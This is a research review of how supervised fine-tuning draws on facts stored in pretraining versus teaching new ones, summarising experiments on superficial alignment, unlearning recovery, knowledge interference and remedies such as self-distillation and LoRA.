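Here $b$ is a constant. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply performance by about 1.6. When Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' errors, they found that style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve. They also found that models trained for reasoning were better than base models at learning and using information from after the pretraining cutoff. This last finding is also an objection to the claim about knowledge, but it concerns how well a model takes in new information and does not show that a few thousand question-answer pairs supply much of it.

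In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They trained only the last layer of each base Llama 2 model to imitate the probabilities of the corresponding chat model. The last layer turns the result of the model's internal computation into a score for every possible next token, so training it can change which words the model prefers but not what the earlier layers compute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

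| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Tuned by the LIMA method | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| Base model with adjusted last layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Chat model | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

On average, the new last layer recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA. In one mathematics problem, about the total price of some pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer bought. With the new layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and worked through the purchases correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694, the total the chat model reached. The change of wording led the model to a better method but did not fix its arithmetic.

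Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is not entirely superficial. The remaining gap on factual questions is harder to interpret, because the chat models had much more training than the last layer could absorb. The gap could reflect new facts, better access to old ones or a greater readiness to deny misconceptions. The 13B model's rise from 23% to 51% with the LIMA method is closer to the small-dataset case, and it came from general examples of good responses, not from practice on TruthfulQA.

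### Task complexity

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which the original hypothesis did not define. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced it with a measurable quantity, the amount of information that someone has to add to a model to make it perform a task well. They define it as:

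$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\ \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. $\delta$ is the target score, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights, $\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)$ is its average score on the task, and $\operatorname{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The task complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with access to the model, not counting the weights or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is that many tasks require a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

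No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in several ways and kept the best ones. Some contained a compressed prompt with solved examples. Others contained compressed training examples and code to fine-tune the model on them, or a small set of additional weights. They compressed text using the model's own predictions, so more likely text takes fewer bits. A string to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the example from the first section, the model gave "Punta" a probability of 0.05 and then "Gorda" 0.90, so the answer would take about 4.5 bits. This length is the training loss from that section in different units.

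In the study's best-known result, a 151-kilobyte program raised the GSM8K score of Olmo 3 32B, an open model, to 78.4%. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised it to 72.2%. Without any such program, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, 3,992 bits raised the English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

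The definition also answers some of the objections. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that a few examples don't bring a model to its maximum score. A short program can still reach a high score, and the target $\delta$ specifies which score is meant. Chen and colleagues' last-layer method turned out to be an inefficient way to adapt a model, because its programs were neither short nor especially accurate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a change to the last layer can bring it out.

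SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was harder to adapt. It reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly as large as the model itself. After its developers post-trained it, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Post-training apparently made the ability much easier to reach, but it included the GSM8K training data, which could explain part of the change.

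The measured lengths are also only upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. Nobody has measured how long a program would have to be without the model, so how much information the model contributes is unknown. The main experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and none tested factual recall.

For recall, a short program would be weaker evidence. If all 365 birthdays are equally likely, recording one takes about 8.5 bits, so a 151-kilobyte program would have room for more than 100,000 of them, not counting the space needed to record whose they were. The program for Olmo 3 shows that very little added information can bring out mathematical ability, but a program of the same size could add many facts. Separating elicited facts from new ones requires an experiment that tracks which facts the base model already had.

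### Sixty questions

Ye and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024. They first sorted facts into five levels by how often the base model gave the right answer in 210 sentence completions. They then fine-tuned four base models on questions from 12 topics about locations, and tested them on other questions from the same topics (in-domain) and on questions from 12 unrelated topics (out-of-domain). The smallest training sets had 60 questions, spread evenly over the 12 topics, and each set contained facts from a single level. They repeated every run with five different random sets.

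The table shows accuracy on in-domain questions after training on 60 of the best-stored facts, those that the base model had completed correctly more than 75% of the time. The columns group the test questions by how often the base model's completions were correct.

| Model | 0 | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.4 | 19.8 | 69.8 | 87.4 | 86.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.2 | 16.7 | 68.5 | 83.4 | 88.7 |
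| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.2 | 16.4 | 63.8 | 83.6 | 91.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.2 | 19.6 | 80.5 | 90.8 | 96.0 |

Accuracy after fine-tuning depended overwhelmingly on how well the base model had stored the fact. In the middle columns, the tuned models were right more often than the base models. Some of this gain may come from how the answers were chosen rather than from training. The base models' answers were sampled randomly, while the tuned models always gave their most probable answer, and an answer that appears in 60% of samples will usually be the most probable one.

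Larger training sets brought little or no gain. Ye and colleagues tried six sizes, from 60 questions to every available question at a given level, and most models did best or nearly best with 60. On in-domain questions, training on 960 examples or the full set gave worse results than training on smaller sets. If the models had been answering test questions with facts from the training questions, thousands of additional facts should have helped. The results are consistent with models learning from a few examples what kind of answer to give, then relying on facts they had already stored.

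Facts that the base model had never produced matter most here, because a gain on them could indicate new knowledge. In-domain accuracy on these facts stayed between about 0.2% and 8% across all models and training sets. The higher figures came from training on poorly stored facts (see the next table).

| Model | In-domain, after training on never-produced facts | In-domain, after training on best-stored facts | Out-of-domain, after training on never-produced facts | Out-of-domain, after training on best-stored facts |
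|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.80 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 7.62 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.72 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 7.85 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

Training Qwen-2-7B on 60 questions about facts it had never produced raised its accuracy on other facts it had never produced to nearly 8%, but only when the test questions covered the same topics as the training questions. On unrelated topics, no model reached 1% after training on any of the 60-question sets.

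A likely explanation is that the models learned which answers are common in the 12 location topics, though Ye and colleagues did not test this. If a model's usual guess for the country of an obscure village is France, then that guess is wrong for every village at the lowest level. Training on 60 such facts could shift the guess toward other frequent answers, some of which would be right. Those answers would not help with unrelated topics. A later section covers this effect of base rates. Some of the gain may also come from facts that the model had stored but had not produced in 210 completions.

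The small gain came with a considerable loss of accuracy on in-domain questions about the best-stored facts. Qwen-2-7B answered 72.7% of these questions correctly after training on never-produced facts, compared with 96.0% after training on best-stored facts. For LLaMA-2-13B, the figures were 67.0% and 88.7%.

### Training on wrong answers

If fine-tuning works by bringing out stored facts, the training answers may not have to be correct. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning or Self-aligning?* with multiple-choice questions from medicine, history, engineering and law. They gave each base model a few solved examples and recorded which option it chose for every question. They then built three training sets of equal size.

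One set contained multiple-choice questions that the base model had answered correctly. Another contained questions that it had answered wrongly, paired with the correct answers. The third had the same questions as the second, but paired each one with the base model's wrong answer. Each set also included explanations for the answers and an equal amount of general instruction data.

The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-13B after training on medical questions.

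| Test questions | Trained on correct answers the model had given | Trained on correct answers the model had not given | Trained on the model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same medical dataset | 40.83 | 36.05 | 34.41 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 55.43 | 35.06 | 52.13 |
| Other subjects in MMLU | 54.21 | 35.77 | 50.98 |

On the medical questions from MMLU, the model trained on wrong answers scored 52.13%, and the one trained on the correct answers to the same questions scored 35.06%. The gap was smaller in other cases. Ren and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in four subjects with three kinds of test. Training on the model's own wrong answers gave better results than training on the correct ones in 45 of these 48 comparisons, with average advantages of 5 to 10 points. One of the three exceptions is in the first row of the table.

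A model that trains only on false medical answers and then gets 52% of new medical questions right can't have got its medical knowledge from those answers. Training answers therefore don't have to be correct for a model to score well, and evaluators can't treat a high score after fine-tuning as evidence that the training data taught the subject.

The comparison is between differently tuned models, and much of the gap may reflect damage done by the second set, in which the option the base model preferred was always wrong. A model could fit such data partly by learning to avoid whichever option seems most likely, which would lower its score in every subject. LLaMA-2-13B did lose about as much on other subjects as on medicine. The result does not show that wrong answers are good for a model, or that fine-tuning can never add a fact.

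A further experiment by Ren and colleagues is consistent with this interpretation. For questions that the base models had answered wrongly, they added the necessary knowledge to the prompt, so that the models could reach the correct answer by reading it, without having to contradict what they had stored. Average accuracy across three models and all the tests rose from 35.6% to 42.8%.

Agreement with the base model was only part of the explanation. Ren and colleagues found that training on a mixture of correct answers the model had not given and wrong answers it had given usually worked better than training on either kind alone. The best predictor of a good score was how closely the tuned model's ranking of the options on the test questions matched the base model's. Across 96 tuned models, after allowing for each base model's own score, the correlation was about 0.8 for Mistral-7B and between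 0.56 and 0.87 for LLaMA-2-13B. For LLaMA-2-7B it was too weak to distinguish from zero. A high correlation would also arise if some training sets damaged the model, since damage changes the rankings and lowers the score.

### Restoring suppressed facts

Ren and colleagues showed that the models' knowledge didn't come from the training answers, but medical questions may still be related to one another. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used independent facts. They were studying unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular facts, and wanted to know whether the facts were gone or only suppressed.

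One of Deeb and Roger's datasets lists 20th-century events and the years they happened. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Knowing one of these dates is practically no help in answering a question about the other. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had learned many such dates in pretraining, and applied several unlearning methods until it did much worse on them. They then fine-tuned it on 628 of the suppressed facts and tested it on 157 others with four-option multiple-choice questions.

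To measure how much came back, they compared the result with that of the original model after the same fine-tuning:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the suppressed model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning}}$$

Both accuracies are for the 157 facts that were not used to fine-tune either model. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method. For example, if the original model reached 80%, the suppressed model would reach at least 70%. Those 157 dates can't be inferred from the other 628, so they must still have been in the weights.

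This inference depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger also ran a control with invented people and randomly chosen birth years, which Llama 3 could not have seen in pretraining. When they trained it on some of the birth years and tested it on the rest, the highest accuracy was 31.2%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The margin of error was about 5 points, and the best of several results tends to be inflated by chance, so this is little or no evidence of learning. The same kind of training that brought back suppressed dates could not produce birth years that the model had never stored.

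They also built a case in which they knew the facts were still in the model. They taught the model invented birthdays until it got 98% right, then suppressed them by changing only a part of the network that had not been involved in learning them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but training on other suppressed birthdays brought it back to 83%.

Recovery can fail, however. When Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays in the ordinary way and then applied their three usual unlearning methods, two of them kept the recovery rate below 35%, not far from chance. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to erase. When a fact isn't recovered, the model could also still hold it in a form that this training can't bring out.

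The event-date result shows that training on a small question-answer dataset, with only hundreds of facts, can greatly raise accuracy on test facts the dataset contains no information about. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary base models. Deeb and Roger had suppressed all the dates together, so training that restored some of them could easily restore the others. When a base model fails to give a date, it may have stored that date only weakly, and there may be no common obstacle for training to remove.

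### Why well-stored facts make better training examples

If training examples mainly help a model use what it has stored, some examples should help more than others. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that training on well-stored facts works better than training on obscure ones, and proposed a mechanism to explain the difference.

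A model can answer a question such as "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" from what it has stored about Wallock, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation, such as "actor". If the model has stored little about him, the second method fits the training example just as well. Training on many such examples can teach a model to rely more on the type of question and less on the name. It may then give a generic answer even about people whose occupation it has stored.

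Ghosal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a very small transformer with a single layer. For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ (the type of fact) and answer $a$, they define its salience, a measure of how strongly the model has stored it, as:

$$S(s, r, a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\, \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi$ turns a token into a vector, and $W_V$ is the matrix that holds the model's associations. A large $S$ means that the subject alone points strongly to the right answer. The model divides its attention between the subject and the wording of the question, and it can answer wrongly if the attention to the subject, $\text{Att}_s$, falls too low:

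$$\text{Att}_s \leq \frac{d}{S(s, r, a)}$$

The constant $d$ is the same for all the facts being compared. With $d = 1$, a fact with a salience of 10 is safe until the subject's share of attention falls to 0.1, but a fact with a salience of 2 is already at risk at 0.5. Each training step shifts attention toward the part of the question that better predicts the right answer. For a poorly stored fact, this tends to be the wording. All questions of the same type share that wording, so the shift affects every other subject too. Training on well-stored facts shifts attention back toward the subject.

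To test whether unfamiliar facts caused this effect, Ghosal and colleagues pretrained small models on artificial facts, including every fact used later. Fine-tuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest, even though the models could recall all of these facts in their original form. The gap shrank with further pretraining, which gave the models more chances to store the rare facts firmly.

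They then ran a controlled test on a large language model, using questions from PopQA, a dataset about subjects of varying popularity. Every training question had one of three answers, "USA", "soccer" or "actor", none of which was correct for any test question. One training set asked about popular subjects, such as the carmaker Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones. The model scored 20.1% without fine-tuning, 37.4% after training on obscure subjects and 44.5% after training on popular ones.

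Copying the training answers could only have lowered these scores, so the gains can't come from learning which answers are common. Some of the initial rise probably comes from learning the answer format, because the scoring required an exact match. Format can't explain the 7-point difference between the two training sets, since both had the same kinds of question and the same answers. This difference was largest for the less popular test subjects and almost absent for the most popular fifth. The model trained on popular subjects also attended more to the tokens of the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

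A 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.4% on history questions from MMLU after fine-tuning on the half of the training questions most familiar to it, 55.6% with the less familiar half and 58.8% with all of them. Leaving out the less familiar half improved the score, which would be surprising if the model were mainly learning history from the training questions.

But the best-stored facts may not be the best ones to train on. In the out-of-domain tests of Ye and colleagues, none of the four models did best after training on facts from the top level. LLaMA-2-13B averaged 26.9% across the five levels after training on those facts, and 39.4% after training on facts that it had completed correctly 25–50% of the time. This is compatible with the results of Ghosal and colleagues, because the popular halves in their study were broader and would have included many moderately stored facts.

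Which training examples work best also depends on the model. When Ye and colleagues trained three models on the same 60 questions, LLaMA-3-8B came within 1.5 points of its best average in-domain score, while LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-2-7B fell 14.3 and 13.4 points short of theirs. Each model had stored a different share of the facts in those questions.

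## Learning facts that pretraining did not supply

A model can learn new facts from fine-tuning. If it trains on the same question-answer pairs enough times, it will answer nearly all of them correctly, including those whose answers it never produced before fine-tuning. In controlled experiments, however, models learned these new facts later than familiar ones and began to get other facts wrong as they learned them. They also barely improved on test questions about unknown facts that were not in the training data.

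### Known and unknown facts in one training set

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown facts (those the base model never produced in 170 attempts) in a training set, while keeping its size at 6,142 question-answer pairs and its mix of 12 question types constant. They fine-tuned all the weights of PaLM 2-S for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), by which point the model answered every training question correctly. They compared this final model with the version saved when accuracy on the development set was highest, usually after 5 to 10 epochs.

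The model learned the known facts much faster than the Unknown ones. At the early stopping point, it answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it learned more of the Unknown ones, its accuracy on test questions fell. Training sets with more Unknown facts gave lower test accuracy at every length of training, by up to 14 percentage points.

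A set with more Unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could explain the lower accuracy. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without Unknown examples did much better, and their accuracy had barely changed since the early stopping point. Long training was therefore harmful only when the model was learning Unknown facts. Stopping early avoids the harm but leaves most of the new facts unlearned.

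### What the model gained and lost

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on sets that each contained only one category of fact, and on a set with the natural mixture of categories. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, overall and by category.

| Training facts | Stopping point | All | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | early | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
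| HighlyKnown | 50 epochs | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | early | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 50 epochs | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | early | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| WeaklyKnown | 50 epochs | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 17.2 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | early | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Unknown | 50 epochs | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |
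| Natural mixture | early | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Natural mixture | 50 epochs | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 | 2.5 |

Accuracy on Unknown test questions stayed between 0.4% and 3.2% whatever the model was trained on. It was highest after 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts alone, which also cut overall accuracy to 25.8%.

The test set had 10,481 questions, of which 2,464 were HighlyKnown, 2,699 MaybeKnown, 1,856 WeaklyKnown and 3,462 Unknown. Together with the percentages above, these counts imply that between the early stopping point and the 50th epoch, the model trained on Unknown facts gained about 90 correct answers on Unknown questions and 106 on WeaklyKnown ones, but lost about 980 on HighlyKnown questions and 440 on MaybeKnown ones. Learning more than 6,000 new facts therefore gave the model at most about 90 other Unknown facts.

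Accuracy can also differ by about ten points between two training sets that both contain only facts the model already had. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave 69.9% on MaybeKnown test questions, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, with practically no loss on other test questions.

### A regression for the damage

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear regression. They recorded test accuracy after each epoch for training sets with different shares of Unknown facts, along with the number of training examples the model had fitted, meaning that it answered them correctly. The result was:

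$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has fitted. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Fitting an Unknown example lowers accuracy slightly more than fitting a known example raises it.

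In a hypothetical training set, half the examples are known and half are Unknown. If the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones at the early stopping point, those fitted examples make up 45% and 5% of the whole set. By the 50th epoch the model has fitted every example, so each share is 50%.

$$\text{Stopped early: } 36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 39.8$$

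$$\text{Trained to the end: } 36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.50 - 8.3 \times 0.50 = 36.4$$

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracies of 43.0% and 38.8% for this mixture. The formula predicts a fall of 3.4 points, compared with the measured 4.2, but both of its predicted accuracies are 2 to 3 points too low. For a set of only Unknown facts trained to the end, it predicts 28.6%, which is nearly 3 points too high. The linear formula is useful for estimating the direction and rough size of the damage to accuracy, but it predicts a particular model's score poorly.

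The damage also extended to seven types of question that were absent from training, where the coefficients were +3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones. For example, learning where an obscure village is could make the model worse at identifying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers that its stored knowledge does not support.

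### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2026 that the model forgets facts it already knew as it learns new ones. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested on other HighlyKnown facts, so every wrong answer was about a fact the base model had reliably known. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, test accuracy peaked at 93% within two epochs, while the model was learning the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. When they left the Unknown facts out of training, accuracy held steady at about 96%.

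They considered three possible causes: the model might be learning to guess, it might be running out of capacity, or the new facts might interfere with old ones that it represents similarly. To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak, but with a million identifiers it fell by no more than 4. If lack of capacity alone were the cause, both kinds of name should have hurt accuracy.

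They then mixed random pieces into the invented names to vary the resemblance by degrees. The similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities, where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. Each training set had 10,000 invented places.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on real places |
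|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector $k$, its key, and each answer has a vector $u$. Suppose the model takes one training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$. The score it gives to any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ then changes by:

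$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\ k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets denote dot products, which measure how much two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. If learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 1, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises by 0.7 if the overlap between the two subjects is 0.7, but by only 0.1 if the overlap is 0.1. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once the score of "Greece" for Milan exceeds the score of "Italy".

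Over many new facts, the pushes toward different countries partly cancel, but what remains still grows with their number. The probability of forgetting is approximately:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2$$

$m_h$ is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors, and $g$ is a decreasing function. For 10,000 new facts with an overlap of 0.7 each, $\sqrt{S_h}$ is 70. With an overlap of 0.1 it is 10, so the disturbance is one seventh as strong. The formula also implies that the model first forgets facts whose right answers had a small lead. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, because a real network is far more complicated.

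These results fit interference well, but they don't quite rule out a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name without also guessing about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Better evidence for interference comes from the model's internal representations of the real places it had not trained on. These shifted by about 5% while the model learned the question format, whichever names the training set used. They then shifted no further if the training set used identifiers, but reached about 11% if it used name-like places. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a related error in written responses, in which fully fine-tuned models wrongly reuse words from training examples on similar subjects.

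Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed up the 60-question experiment in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, training five Llama models for a single epoch on location questions. Most did best with about 240 examples. When trained on facts it had never produced, LLaMA-3-8B scored nearly 9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. The earlier experiment had found that smaller models got worse at recalling well-stored facts, and LLaMA-3-70B did too. It answered 72% of questions about its best-stored facts correctly after training on 1,920 never-produced ones, compared with 90% after training on well-stored ones. The damage was also visible in how much the weights changed.

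Ye and colleagues compared the probabilities that LLaMA-3-8B gave to possible answers before and after tuning. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence fell as the number of training examples increased from 60 to 240, then rose with more examples, most steeply for poorly stored facts. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose.

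They next undid part of the training by restoring the most-changed weights to their original values. More than 70% of the total change was in 1% of the weights. The table shows LLaMA-3-8B's average accuracy on location questions after training on 1,920 examples.

| Weights restored | Trained on never-produced facts | Trained on best-stored facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.96 | 55.22 |
| 1% | 46.73 | 55.88 |
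| 10% | 52.10 | 58.24 |
| 20% | 54.81 | 58.66 |
| 40% | 55.44 | 56.50 |
| 60% | 1.48 | 0.60 |

Restoring 40% of the weights undid about 96% of the total change, and it raised the score of the model trained on never-produced facts by more than 10 points. Most of the change from training was therefore useless or harmful for answering these questions. Restoring 60% made the score collapse. Missing facts can't explain this, because the restored model was then almost identical to the base model, which had them. The restored model had probably stopped answering in the required format. If so, small changes spread over many weights had taught the model the format, and the large changes had mostly damaged its recall.

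### Ways to limit the damage

If the new facts don't matter, one remedy is to prevent the model from learning them. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and appear to store much of the factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained only one kind at a time. If the new facts do matter, they recommend self-distillation, in which a copy of the model saved early in training acts as a teacher. The loss becomes:

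$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the training answers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and those of the model in training, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, determines how much it counts. They made the teacher by training for one epoch on known facts, so it had learned the format but no new facts. The results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B were:

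| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, self-distillation | about 93% or more | 91% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost no facts. With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts as in ordinary training, and its accuracy on other known facts fell only about 2 points from its peak. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, with final accuracies of 78% to 84%. A possible reason, based on the memory model, is that interference depends on how a change affects the scores of possible answers, and the overall size of the weight change is a poor guide to that effect.

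Both remedies also reduced forgetting on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 when they trained only the attention layers. A judge model rated responses slightly higher after self-distillation than after standard training, and slightly lower after attention-only training.

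Developers can also change the training answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on a mixed set in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to the Unknown half. The model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That accuracy was the same after 50 epochs, so the late decline had disappeared. But the model correctly answered only 36% of all the test questions, compared with 43% for the model that trained on the real answers and stopped early.

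Becker and colleagues extended this idea in 2026 to long responses that mix known and unknown claims. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes the claims in each training response that the base model can't consistently recall, and has a stronger model rewrite the rest. If too little is left, the method replaces the response with a refusal. They applied it to 3,468 conversations and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the result. They asked the fine-tuned model for descriptions of 500 varied entities (the WildHalu benchmark) and biographies of 500 people, and checked each claim against web pages or Wikipedia.

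| Test | Training responses | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu | original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu | rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |
| Biographies | original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The model made fewer false claims, but also far fewer true ones. On biographies, a score that counts refusals as fully correct rose from 34 to 76. If the 252 refusals among the 500 responses each score 100, the other 248 responses must average about 52, so much of the rise came from declining to answer. Becker and colleagues describe the result as a more cautious response policy.

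They also ran a controlled test that varied only the share of known claims. Each training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. When the base model knew all the factual claims in the ordinary responses, the tuned model refused 214 of the 500 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were correct. When half the claims were unknown, it refused 13 and got 39.5% right, and when all were unknown, it refused 4 and got 39.1% right. Since the number of training refusals was the same each time, the models must have learned different rules for when to refuse. A model can learn to refuse when it lacks the facts if it sees refusals only in those cases, but training on confident statements of unknown facts gives it conflicting examples. This supports the idea that models learn a habit of guessing, which may well operate alongside interference.

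### Adding facts with LoRA

Many developers don't train all the weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,000 by 14,000 matrix and a rank of 1, LoRA trains 18,000 numbers instead of 56 million.

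In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) added rank-1 adapters to the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. They collected 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and trained the model for ten epochs on between 1 and 3,000 of the questions it couldn't answer. They tested it on the whole collection, including the training questions, and counted the facts that moved to a better or worse category of knowledge.

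| New facts in training | Share of them learned | Facts that moved up | Facts that moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 2.1% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 98% | 6.7% | 17.2% |
| 500 | 100% | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 22.2% | 23.5% |

Even this very small addition could hold nearly 3,000 new facts, but in every row more facts moved down than up. The 3,000 training questions make up 14% of the collection, so they probably account for most of the 22.2% in the last row.

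Training on ten facts did more damage than training on 3,000. The model began repeating a few answers. In some runs with ten new facts, it answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times, and the number of different answers it gave fell by about half. Before training, the model declined to answer 15% of the questions. After learning one new fact it declined far fewer, and after ten it declined none, so some of its new correct answers came from questions it used to decline. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also tended to fall. The learning rate was high, and Pletenev and colleagues did not try early stopping, so gentler training might have done less harm.

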